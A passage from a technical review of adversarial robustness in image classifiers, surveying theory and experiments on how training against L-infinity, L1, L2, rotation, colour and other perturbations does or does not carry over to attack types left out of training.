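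Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to every pair of norms $L_p$ and $L_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$ and $p<2$, such as L4/3 and L4. Under L2, the perturbations needed to change the two kinds of feature are similar in size, and neither size depends on $d$, so L2 training doesn't overwhelmingly favor one kind. This may partly explain why L2 training protected better than L-infinity training against the held-out attacks in ImageNet-UA, although the toy task is much too simple to establish that.

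They also proved a version for rotations and small shifts. Here the features lie on a grid, the strong feature is itself slightly noisy, and the attacker can move it to any of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=49$. A model can resist these attacks by ignoring every position the strong feature could occupy and using the weak features, whose order doesn't matter. But L-infinity noise overwhelms the weak features. The average error over the two attack types is at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$, so when $N$ is large, robustness to one type nearly rules out robustness to the other.

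### What the toy task leaves open about real images

The theorem depends on the sizes of the attacks as well as their types. If the L-infinity limit were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the attack would move the mean of the weak sum from 200 to 100, and the sum's sign would still be right 84% of the time. The same classifier is 97.6% accurate under the L1 attack, so its average error across the two attacks would be only about 9%, and the two types would no longer be exclusive. To apply Theorem 1 to photographs, we would need to know how strongly each attack can change each useful feature. The formula above gives this directly, but nobody can read it off an image.

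Tramèr and Boneh stress that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily imply that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize only that current models learn superficial statistics of images, some of which behave like the weak features. On real images, robustness to one attack type does not seem to strictly exclude robustness to another. In the ImageNet-UA matrix, L2 training gave substantial protection against several very different attacks, and the models that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two attack types at once did worse than models trained on a single type but much better than chance.

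*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) derives a similar conflict between robustness to ordinary $L_p$ attacks and robustness to attacks that change a picture's colours, without assuming a particular distribution. A small $L_p$ change of size $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_q$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $1/p+1/q=1$, so a robust model needs a small gradient. A small colour change can move the image only along certain directions, which span a subspace $V_c$. To ignore small colour changes completely, a model needs a gradient at right angles to $V_c$.

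The gradient cannot simply be zero, because the model still has to respond to the content of the picture. Xie and colleagues express this as a requirement $\langle g,u\rangle\ge C$, where $u$ is a direction that matters for the task and $C$ is a required margin. The smallest gradients that meet it satisfy

$$\min_g\|g\|_q=\frac{C}{\|u\|_p},\qquad \min_{g\perp V_c}\|g\|_q\ge\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}_p(u,V_c)}$$

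where $\mathrm{dist}_p(u,V_c)$ is the distance from $u$ to the colour subspace. If $u$ lies partly along the colour directions, this distance is smaller than the length of $u$, so the gradient has to be larger.

In a two-dimensional example with L2 attacks, let $u=(3,4)$, let the first axis be the colour direction, and let $C=20$. Without requiring colour invariance, the shortest adequate gradient is $(2.4,3.2)$, with length 4. Its first component is not zero, so the model is vulnerable to colour attacks. If that component must be zero, the shortest adequate gradient becomes $(0,5)$, with length 5. The model is now insensitive to small colour changes, but a small L2 attack can raise its loss by 25% more than before.

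This argument assumes less about the data than the toy task does, but its conclusion is narrower. It holds only for small changes, and it compares the best possible gradients, which a trained network need not have. Invariance would also sacrifice nothing if $u$ had no colour component. Experiments by Xie and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, do fit the predicted conflict. One earlier method that trains on both kinds of attack reached 25.5% accuracy under an L-infinity attack, as good as training on that attack alone, but only 2.9% under a colour attack. Another kept 30.3% under the colour attack but fell to 4.7% under L-infinity. In the images, the $L_p$ attacks mostly changed fine detail, while the colour attack shifted broad areas together.

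### A model can defeat the search instead of the attack

Trainers use whatever perturbation their attack finds in place of the true worst case, so a model can lower its training loss by making damaging perturbations hard to find.

In the crudest case, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large perturbations from the single-step fast gradient sign method overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces. These networks had no robustness to projected gradient descent, even though both attacks were of the same type and size. Tramèr and Boneh had a similar problem with their own L1 attack, which at each step changes only a chosen share of the input values, those with the largest gradients. When they kept that share fixed during training, the model overfitted and did not become generally robust, so they had to vary it at random between the top 20% and the top 0.5% of values.

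Gradient masking is a common reason that robustness to one perturbation type fails to carry over to another. A model masks its gradients when harmful perturbations exist nearby but the gradient of the loss does little to help an attacker find them. Attacks such as projected gradient descent then fail, and the model looks robust.

The best-studied case is a model that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They trained it against L-infinity changes, which could alter each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack of that type. The protection also seemed to carry over to L2 changes. When they tested the model with L2 attacks by projected gradient descent, they reported that it retained "significant resistance", with quite good accuracy even at an L2 size of 4.5.

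Within months, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) showed that images that broke the L-infinity limit could fool the model with very little visible distortion. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) then tested the model against many attacks, including some that don't use gradients. Under L2 changes of up to 1.5, the model kept 88% accuracy against projected gradient descent but 37% against the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final answers. The median L2 change needed to fool the model was 1.4, compared with more than 5 in the original evaluation and 1.1 for an undefended network. When the attacker tried to change as few pixels as possible, the trained model was less robust than the undefended one, with a median of 4 pixels needed to fool it compared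 with 9.

Tramèr and Boneh found the cause by inspecting the first layer of the network. Nearly all of its filters had very small weights. Three had a single large weight and acted as thresholds, of the form

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a(x-0.3))\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathrm{ReLU}(a(x-0.7))$$

where $x$ is a pixel, $a$ is a positive constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Take one of the actual filters, with a threshold of 0.3 and $a=1.34$. Most MNIST pixels are black background. An L-infinity attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, where the filter still outputs 0, so the change disappears in the first layer. That is genuine protection.

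An L2 attacker with an allowance of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, and an L1 attacker with an allowance of 10 can do this to ten. Raising one pixel to just 0.8 increases the filter's output from 0 to 0.67, which can overwhelm the rest of the signal. But an attack that follows gradients starts at 0, and the filter's slope is zero everywhere below the threshold, so the gradient does not show which pixels are worth changing. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around some images and found that it rose in sharp steps with flat stretches between them.

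Gradient-free attacks avoid this problem. The Pointwise Attack, for example, adds random black and white specks until the model gets the picture wrong, then restores pixels one at a time for as long as the answer stays wrong. Tramèr and Boneh compared such attacks with gradient-based ones on 1,000 test images, using L2 changes of up to 2 and L1 changes of up to 10. The figures are accuracies in percent:

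| MNIST model trained against | L2, projected gradient descent | L2, Boundary Attack | L1, gradient-based attack | L1, Pointwise Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 72.1 |
| L-infinity | 78.1 | 14.0 | 66.9 | 15.0 |
| L2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 70.4 | 89.7 |

Gradient-free attacks are normally weaker than gradient-based ones because they search with less information, and they are weaker against the undefended and L2-trained models. Against the L-infinity-trained model, however, they are stronger by more than 50 points. Anyone who had run only the gradient-based attacks would have concluded that L-infinity training protects against L2 attacks slightly better than L2 training does (78.1% versus 74.7%).

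In L2 training with projected gradient descent, the threshold filters would have given a lower training loss than the solution the L2 model found. Tramèr and Boneh describe the model as stuck in a worse local minimum, and it is genuinely robust because it got stuck there. A more thorough optimiser might have found the thresholds and produced a model that only looked robust. The models they trained against all three norms at once did learn such thresholds, and part of their apparent L1 and L2 robustness was spurious.

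Li and colleagues had earlier attributed the effect to the trained model's small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh reply that small gradients don't explain why gradient-based attacks still work well under L-infinity. They argue that the thresholds do explain it, because an L-infinity attack keeps most pixels within a range where no filter switches on or off. They also object to the word "overfitting", which Schott and colleagues use for the L-infinity model. The model resists L-infinity changes, as it was trained to do. The mistake was to infer robustness to other perturbations from a test that could not detect a lack of it.

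The thresholds also connect masking to the conflict between features. Schott and colleagues took an ordinary network, with no adversarial training, and rounded each pixel to black or white before classification. This raised its accuracy under L-infinity changes of 0.3 from 0% to 64%, but lowered its accuracy under L2 changes of 1.5 from 8% to 3%. Rounding removes small changes to any number of pixels, but not large changes to a few. So the thresholds would have failed to protect against L1 and L2 attacks even if they had hidden no gradients, and the masking only delayed the discovery of this failure.

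Gradient masking probably matters less on natural images, whose pixels take many values between black and white. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's model trained against L-infinity perturbations had 19.4% accuracy under their gradient-based L1 attack and 52.7% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. The gradient-based attack was stronger, as is normal when gradients aren't masked. Protection failed to carry over to L1 perturbations here too, but the gradient-based attack revealed the failure.

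### What counts as unforeseen

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a precise way to state what the attacker may do that the trainer did not expect, which we need before we can ask how much protection can be lost. The paper represents a threat model as a function $N$ that assigns to each input $x$ a set $N(x)$ of permitted inputs, including $x$ itself. The trainer uses a source threat model $S$, and the attacker uses a target threat model $T$.

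The adversary is foreseen if every $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$. The attacker then has no options that the trainer did not consider, so low loss on the source guarantees low loss on the target. The adversary is unforeseen if $T$ is a strict superset of $S$. A model trained on L-infinity changes up to 8/255 and attacked with changes up to 12/255 meets this definition. An L2 attack usually does not, because neither set contains the other. Dai and colleagues handle this case by defining the target as the union of the source and the new attack.

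Kang and colleagues use "unforeseen" more loosely in the original 2019 ImageNet-UA paper. They call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know about it and it leaves the true label unchanged. The definition by Dai and colleagues depends only on the set of changes the attack can make and the set the defence was designed for, but Kang and colleagues require no particular relation between these sets. A warping attack is therefore unforeseen for an L-infinity defence, even though it cannot produce most L-infinity changes.

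Dai and colleagues point to a defence that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on a broad perceptual attack and then tested on L-infinity, L2, colour and spatial attacks. None of these was used in training, but the broad attack was stronger than all of them and already contained a large portion of their perturbations. Good results in such a test come partly from choosing a broad training attack, and are weaker evidence of robustness to perturbations outside it.

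### Bounding the loss of protection

$L_N(f)$ is the expected loss of a model $f$ when the attacker picks the worst input in $N(x)$, and $\hat L_N(f)$ is the average of that loss over a finite set of training images. The trainer can measure $\hat L_S(f)$ but wants to know $L_T(f)$. Dai and colleagues write the difference, $L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)$, as the sum of a threat model gap, $L_T(f)-L_S(f)$, and a sample gap, $L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)$.

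The sample gap is the difference in loss between training images and new ones, which earlier theory had studied for known attacks. The threat model gap would remain even if the trainer knew the model's exact loss on the source threat model. In the experiments, an L-infinity model had a loss of 0.93 at the training perturbation size of 8/255 and 2.44 at twice that size, a gap of 1.51.

Their bound on the threat model gap rests on how far an attacker can move the model's internal features. They divide the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$ on top, which turns these numbers into class scores. The variation of $h$ over a threat model $N$ is

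$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a,b\in N(x)}\lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert_2\right]$$

For each image, this takes the two permitted versions whose features lie furthest apart, and then averages that distance over images. Theorem 4.2 implies that

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma_{\mathcal G}\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

where $\rho$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal G}$ are Lipschitz constants. If the class scores move by some distance, the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times that distance, and $\sigma_{\mathcal G}$ limits in the same way how far the scores move when the features do. (In full, the theorem is a statement about training algorithms: if an algorithm produces low target variation with high probability, the gap is small with high probability.)

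The proof first bounds the gap between the worst losses in $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ by the largest difference in loss between any point of $T(x)$ and any point of $S(x)$. The Lipschitz constants then bound that difference by a multiple of the distance between the two points' features. By the superset condition, $S(x)$ lies inside $T(x)$, so both points belong to $T(x)$ and the variation bounds the distance between their features.

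The bound is informative only when its right-hand side is small compared with the losses that matter. A model that spreads its confidence evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. If the source loss is 0.9 and the bound adds 0.3, the target loss is at most 1.2, which is still better than guessing. If the bound adds 12, the model could be far worse than guessing. Shrinking the features alone doesn't help, because halving every feature halves the variation but $g$ must then be twice as sensitive to give the same answers.

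There is a more basic obstacle. $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ is a maximum over the attacker's set, and the trainer doesn't know that set. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function $s$, an increasing function with $s(0)=0$ that satisfies

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)\le s(\mathcal{V}(h,S))$$

for every feature extractor the network could learn. If such a function exists, lowering the source variation also lowers the bound on the target, and the trainer can do that without knowing $T$. This is the reasoning behind variation regularization, the training penalty they propose. But the trainer still cannot calculate the bound, because $s$ depends on $T$.

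An expansion function need not exist. If the model was trained on clean images only, $S(x)$ contains just $x$, and the source variation is zero for every feature extractor. It therefore gives no information about the target variation, which can be anything. The toy task of Tramèr and Boneh shows a milder version of the same problem. If the model's only feature is $x_0$, L-infinity changes of up to 0.04 can move it within a range of width 0.08. Also allowing L1 changes of up to 2 widens that range to 4, which is fifty times as wide. A model's features can therefore vary very little under the source attack and still vary a lot under the target attack.

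For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between $L_p$ threat models, provided that the extractor stretches no direction more than $B$ times as much as any other. Going from L2 changes of size $\epsilon_1$ to size $\epsilon_2$ then multiplies the variation by at most $B\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$. The factor can be larger when a different norm is added. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L-infinity change of 8/255 to all of them has an L2 length of about 1.74. If the source is L2 with a limit of 0.5, the factor is roughly $3.5B$.

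They have no such proof for neural networks. They did measure variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each source, at various stages of training, and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points for the L-infinity and L2 pairs they tried. Using lines of this kind, they predicted the loss under attacks that the model had not trained on. The results for models trained on L-infinity changes of 8/255 were:

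| Source variation | Source loss | Target attack | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.90 | 0.93 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| 4.90 | 0.93 | Warping | 9.87 | 5.13 |
| 4.90 | 0.93 | L2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.98 | 1.26 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| 0.98 | 1.26 | Warping | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| 0.98 | 1.26 | L2, 0.5 | 2.64 | 1.27 |

The predictions are much closer for the model with low variation, as the theory suggests. But all six are above 2.3, so a developer could not have used any of them to show that the model would do better than guessing. In the third row, the L2 attack added nothing to the loss, but the prediction was still 7.86. For a model trained on L2 changes of 0.5 and attacked at size 1, the predictions were too low, at 1.91 against a measured 1.93 and, with low variation, 1.16 against 1.51. A valid upper bound cannot be lower than the measured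 loss, and these probably were because the variation and the slope were estimated with imperfect searches. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be quite loose and may predict poorly.

The bound is loose partly because it measures the full width of the target set, including the part on which the model has already trained. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues derive a tighter bound from the directed Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance, measured between features, from any point the target attacker can reach to the nearest point in the source set. Suppose a model has a single feature, which the source attacker can place anywhere from 0 to 1 and the target attacker anywhere from 0 to 1.2. The target variation is 1.2, but no target point is more than 0.2 from the source. The tighter bound falls to zero when the two threat models coincide. It also gives a sensible definition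 of close attacks, as those that have similar effects on the features of this particular model, but it still requires knowledge of the target.

The 2025 paper on updating deployed models, by Dai and colleagues, removes the superset condition. It bounds the difference in loss between any two attacks by adding up how far each can move the class scores from their values on the clean image, multiplying by a Lipschitz constant, and adding a small term for sampling error. That term is about 0.014 for 10,000 images at 95% confidence if the loss never exceeds 1. The bound applies directly to pairs such as L2 and warping, without using their union. However, it stays above zero even when the two attacks are identical. Training can shrink the known attack's contribution to the sum, but an unseen attack's contribution may be as large as before.

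## Does training against several perturbation types solve the problem?

Adding more attack types to a model's training makes the model more robust to those attacks, but it reduces accuracy somewhat and takes much more computing. It helps much less against attacks still missing from training, and it sometimes lowers accuracy under them.

### The max and avg strategies

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two simple extensions of adversarial training. Both attack every training image separately with each of the $n$ perturbation types $S_1,\dots,S_n$. The "max" strategy then trains only on the attacked image with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them with equal weight. For one image, the two losses are

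$$L_{\max}=\max_{i}\ \max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Suppose a picture of a frog has a loss of 0.4 under an L-infinity attack and 1.6 under an L1 attack. The max strategy trains the model only on the L1 version, while the avg strategy trains it on both, using their average loss of 1.0. Max therefore optimizes for union accuracy, the measure that matters when an attacker can choose the attack type, and avg optimizes for mean accuracy across types.

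Either way, the trainer has to run $n$ attacks on every image, so the compute required grows in proportion to $n$. Combining finished models is not an easy way to avoid this. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither.

### What the listed types lose

Comparing a joint model with models that each train on one attack type shows how much robustness it gives up. On CIFAR-10, these specialists reached 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 66.2% under L1 attacks. A single model that matched both would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, and would reach that figure only if the L1 attack succeeded on every image where the L-infinity attack did. Tramèr and Boneh used this ceiling to judge their results. The table gives union accuracies in percent, and "rotation" includes small shifts.

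| Data and attacks | Best single-type model | Avg | Max | No trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 and L-infinity | 53.1 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation | 8.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation | 0.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| MNIST, L1, L2 and L-infinity | 6.8 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 71.8 |

With two types, joint training falls five to eight points short of the ceiling. That gap is modest, especially for rotation, where the best specialist gave almost no protection against the pair. With the three norms on MNIST, the gap grows to about 20 points, partly because of gradient masking by the threshold filters described earlier.

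A conflict between features, like the one in the toy task, may not fully explain the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. The joint models reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so their weakness shows only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorise more because they fail to find features that resist both attacks.

Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black pixels at its edges, which are easy to detect. A system that sent pictures with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the L-infinity specialist would average about 77% accuracy over the two attacks. The avg model reached 73.0%, so a solution with better average accuracy existed and adversarial training did not find it.

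### Multi steepest descent

The max strategy runs every attack to the end before comparing them, so each attack searches only its own set. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one that chooses a norm afresh at each step. They called it multi steepest descent. For each training image it works as follows:

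1. Start with no change, $\delta=0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta$, and from it the most damaging small step under each norm. The L-infinity step moves every value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient itself, and the L1 step moves only a few values with large gradients.
3. Project each result back inside the limit for its own norm, which leaves three candidates.
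4. Compute the loss for each candidate and keep the one with the highest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then train on the final image.

In symbols, with $v_p$ for the step under norm $p$ and $\Pi_p$ for the projection,

$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\left(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\right),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\underset{\delta_p^{t+1}}{\arg\max}\ L(\theta,x+\delta_p^{t+1},y)$$

An attack might take two L2 steps, then an L1 step, then an L-infinity step. Each new candidate lies within the limit for its own norm, so the attack never leaves the union of the three sets. It is also cheaper than max, because all three steps start from the same point and can share one gradient. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used 50 steps per image, while their version of max used 40, 50 and 50 for the three norms, or 140 in total. (Multi steepest descent does have to compute three extra losses at every step.)

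Their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, were:

| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, max | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, avg | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

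The model in the L1 row kept 69.1% accuracy under the gradient-based L1 attack it had trained on, but only 8.4% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. So on natural images, too, a model can learn to make its training attack miss adversarial examples that another attack finds, even though Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity model did not.

Max and avg are also hard to rely on. Avg did better on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST its union accuracy was 34.9%, compared with 42.1% for max and 58.4% for multi steepest descent. To get even these results, Maini and colleagues had to train the CIFAR-10 max and avg models with an L2 limit of 0.3 instead of the 0.5 used in the test, and stop training the MNIST max model after four passes through the data, before it drifted towards L-infinity. Only 10% of the MNIST settings they tried for max gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings for multi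 steepest descent gave more than 50%.

Maini and colleagues also repeated Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 test with L1 and L-infinity attacks. Multi steepest descent reached 63.2%, compared with 61.1% for max and a ceiling of 66.2%. Hou and Liu attribute the limited gains from training on several types to an inherent conflict between the objectives. Some conflict probably remains, but a better search closed about two points of the five-point gap to the ceiling, so part of the apparent conflict was poor optimisation.

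Measured robustness also depends on the test. The same MNIST model scored 65.2% when Maini and colleagues imitated Tramèr and Boneh's tests, but 58.4% when they used their own larger set of attacks with ten random restarts.

### Combining the listed attacks

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who picks one type for each image. An attacker could also mix types, for example by rotating the picture slightly and then adding a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh limited this attacker to a share $\beta$ of the full allowance for one type and $1-\beta$ for the other. At $\beta=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the attacker can rotate the picture by up to 15 degrees instead of 30, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels instead of 3, and change each value by up to 2/255 instead of 4/255.

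They tested models that had trained on both types with the max strategy:

| Data and attacks | Accuracy, one type per image | Accuracy, mixed types |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Mixing two norms gains the attacker little, and for a linear classifier Tramèr and Boneh proved that it gains nothing. If the full L-infinity allowance can shift the classifier's score by $A$ and the full L1 allowance by $B$, a mixture can shift it by at most

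$$\beta A+(1-\beta)B\le\max(A,B)$$

With $A=3$ and $B=2$, an even split achieves 2.5, so the attacker does better by using only the L-infinity perturbation. This roughly holds for neural networks because they are close to linear near an image.

Rotations and shifts do not scale in this way. In the toy task, the attacker picks the most damaging of $N$ positions for the strong feature. Half as many positions usually still include one that is almost as damaging, so half the allowance does much more than half the harm. The attacker can use the other half to add noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for linear classifiers on this task, under a mild condition on the weights, this mixed attack is strictly stronger than either attack alone.

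The fall from 65.7% to 56.0% therefore came from an attack that mixed two perturbation types the model had trained against, each at reduced strength. A trainer could add this mixture as a new type, but the number of possible mixtures grows much faster than the number of types.

### Attacks that stay off the list

ImageNet-UA provides a direct test because its original version kept six attack types out of training. Kang and colleagues trained models for that version against both L-infinity and L2 attacks with the max strategy, using twice the compute of L2 training. The best mUAR was 50.9, compared with 50.7 for L2 training alone.

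Training on L-infinity attacks of size 8 as well as L2 attacks of size 2,400 produced a model that performed almost the same as one trained on the L2 attacks alone. UAR on L-infinity rose from 79.6 to 80.0, mUAR rose from 50.7 to 50.8, and accuracy on clean images fell from 76.8% to 76.5%. The differences may be small because L2 training already protects well against L-infinity attacks.

Less similar pairs gave inconsistent results, even on the attack types used in training. A model trained against L-infinity 4 and elastic 2 scored 68 on L-infinity and 63 on elastic, while one trained against elastic 2 alone scored 37 and 68. Adding L-infinity therefore gained 31 points on L-infinity and lost only five on elastic. But doubling both sizes gave 35 and 65, which is worse on both types than the 36 and 81 from elastic 4 alone. Adding L-infinity attacks to L1 training lowered the scores on both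 types at all three sizes that Kang and colleagues compared.

A small test by Maini and colleagues looks more hopeful. They used multi steepest descent on MNIST to train against only L1 and L-infinity attacks, leaving out L2. Accuracy under an L2 projected gradient descent attack was only 2% lower than with training on all three. However, L2 is about the easiest of the three to leave out. Dai and colleagues cite a result by Croce and Hein that robustness to L1 and L-infinity attacks is enough for robustness to the other $L_p$ norms. The test also used a gradient-based attack, and on MNIST such attacks can miss a model's weaknesses.

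On random corruptions such as blur and compression, training against L2 perturbations alone worked better than training against all three norms. Maini and colleagues' L2 model had the highest accuracy, classifying 82.7% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. The three models trained on all three norms scored between 70.8% and 76.8%, and an ordinary model scored 66.0%. No attacker chooses these corruptions, so the results are only indirect evidence about unforeseen attacks.

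### Adding attacks as they appear

Defenders rarely know every attack type at the start, so they have to update a deployed model without losing the protection it already has. Dai and colleagues (2025) use adversarial training against the first known attack, then fine-tune the model (train it further for a short time) whenever another appears, a process they call continual robust training. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacks arrived in the order L2, spatial (which warps the picture), L-infinity and colour. The initial training took 100 passes through the data, and each update took 10.

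They also add a penalty to the training loss, which they call adversarial L2 regularization:

$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's list of class scores for image $x$, and $C(x_i)$ is the set of images that the known attack can produce from $x_i$. Ordinary adversarial training minimizes only the loss on the attacked image. The penalty also discourages the scores from moving far from their values on the clean image, even when the predicted class stays correct. It follows from the earlier bound on the gap in loss between two attacks. Variation regularization instead penalizes the largest distance between the scores of any two attacked images, and the new penalty is always between half that distance and all of it.

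The most striking result came before any update, when the trainers had used only L2 attacks. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Initial training on L2 | No attack | L2 | Spatial | L-infinity | Colour | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| With the penalty | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |

All three unlisted attacks became less effective, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.7 points and training took about twice as long (17.2 hours instead of 8.7). The large increase in union accuracy depends on the spatial attack, because the ordinary model's union accuracy can't exceed its 2.1% accuracy under that attack. The 48.2% figure is also less certain than the figures for L2 and L-infinity, because Dai and colleagues tested those norms with AutoAttack but tested the spatial attack with 20 steps of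 a single method.

In a broader test with twelve attack types and half the weight on the penalty, union accuracy rose from 0.1% to 5.9% and average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9%, though accuracy under the Gabor and kaleidoscope attacks fell by about one percentage point. The penalty therefore does protect against attacks not used in training, but on most images at least one of the twelve attacks still defeats the model.

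Then came the updates. Dai and colleagues compared several ways of fine-tuning. One is the max strategy on all the attacks known so far. A cheaper one, adapted from Croce and Hein, uses a single attack for each batch of images and picks the attacks that the model currently handles worst more often. The table shows union accuracy over all four attacks after each stage, including the attacks that the trainers had not yet used:

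| Attacks known so far | Sampling, no penalty | Sampling, with penalty | Max, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 1.2 |
| L2, spatial | 13.8 | 15.3 | 12.4 |
| L2, spatial, L-infinity | 28.6 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| All four | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Total training time, hours | 15.7 | 26.9 | 26.8 |

In the second row of the middle column, fine-tuning on the spatial attack raised accuracy under that attack from 48.2% to 65.1%. But accuracy under the still unlisted L-infinity attack fell from 34.0% to 15.4%, which halved the union accuracy. A defender who tracked only the two known attacks would have measured a respectable union accuracy of 55.8% and missed the loss.

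Three updates raised the regularized model's union accuracy by less than four points in total. The unregularized model with max fine-tuning finished about a point higher after the same total time. So the penalty mainly helps by protecting the model before a new attack is known. It also works well with the faster updates, which took around three hours each, while the max updates grew from 4.0 to 8.5 hours as the list of attacks got longer.

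The penalty also reduced forgetting. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary model on the spatial attack alone, its accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, it fell from 69.8% to 62.2%. The next update, on L-infinity attacks alone, cut accuracy under the spatial attack from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it. Even with the penalty, then, each update still needs to include the old attacks.

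Training a model from scratch on all four attacks with max gave the best union accuracy, 37.4%, but took 61 hours. Training from scratch also beat the regularized updates on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally did not improve on plain fine-tuning.

### Twenty-one attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained against many more attacks: the three norms, seventeen attacks from ImageNet-UA and one based on human perception. To measure conflicts between the attacks, they took a CIFAR-10 model already trained against L-infinity, fine-tuned it on one attack after another for three passes each, and recorded how each round changed its accuracy under every attack.

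The changes summed to −0.355, a total loss of 35.5 percentage points across the attacks, even though each round had trained the model to resist something. Training against the pixel attack even lowered accuracy under that attack. Training on the $L_p$ norms improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the other attacks reduced $L_p$ robustness. These figures describe one starting model and one order of attacks, so they don't measure a fixed conflict between each pair of types.

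Mixing the attacks during training avoids much of this damage. Wang and colleagues compared ways of doing so on CIFAR-10, where the starting model had an average accuracy of 33.5% over the 21 attacks:

| Fine-tuning method | Average accuracy over the 21 attacks | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One attack per step, picked at random | 51.4 | 2,387 |
| All attacks at every step (avg) | 51.5 | 47,241 |
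| One attack per step, picked by estimated benefit | 51.8 | 2,408 |

The times are averages over three datasets. The last row is the paper's own method, which estimates from recent losses how much training on each attack helps against that attack and the others, then picks the more useful attacks more often. It beat random choice by less than half a point, about the size of the variation between runs. The more useful finding is that random sampling did as well as avg in a twentieth of the time, so training time need not grow linearly with the number of attacks. But the score is a weighted average in which each norm counts six times as much as any other attack, so it could hide a complete failure against one of the non-norm attacks. All 21 attacks were also used in training, so the 18-point gain doesn't measure robustness to unforeseen types.

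The study's best evidence on attack types left out of training comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues added the non-$L_p$ attacks to training in six groups of three. As they added groups, average accuracy over all the attacks rose steadily and $L_p$ robustness fell slightly. When they added the fourth group (edge, fog and texture), accuracy fell slightly on the fifth group (prison, whirlpool and polkadot), which was not yet in training. Accuracy on the fifth group improved clearly only when they trained on that group too.

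## What has improved robustness to attacks absent from training?

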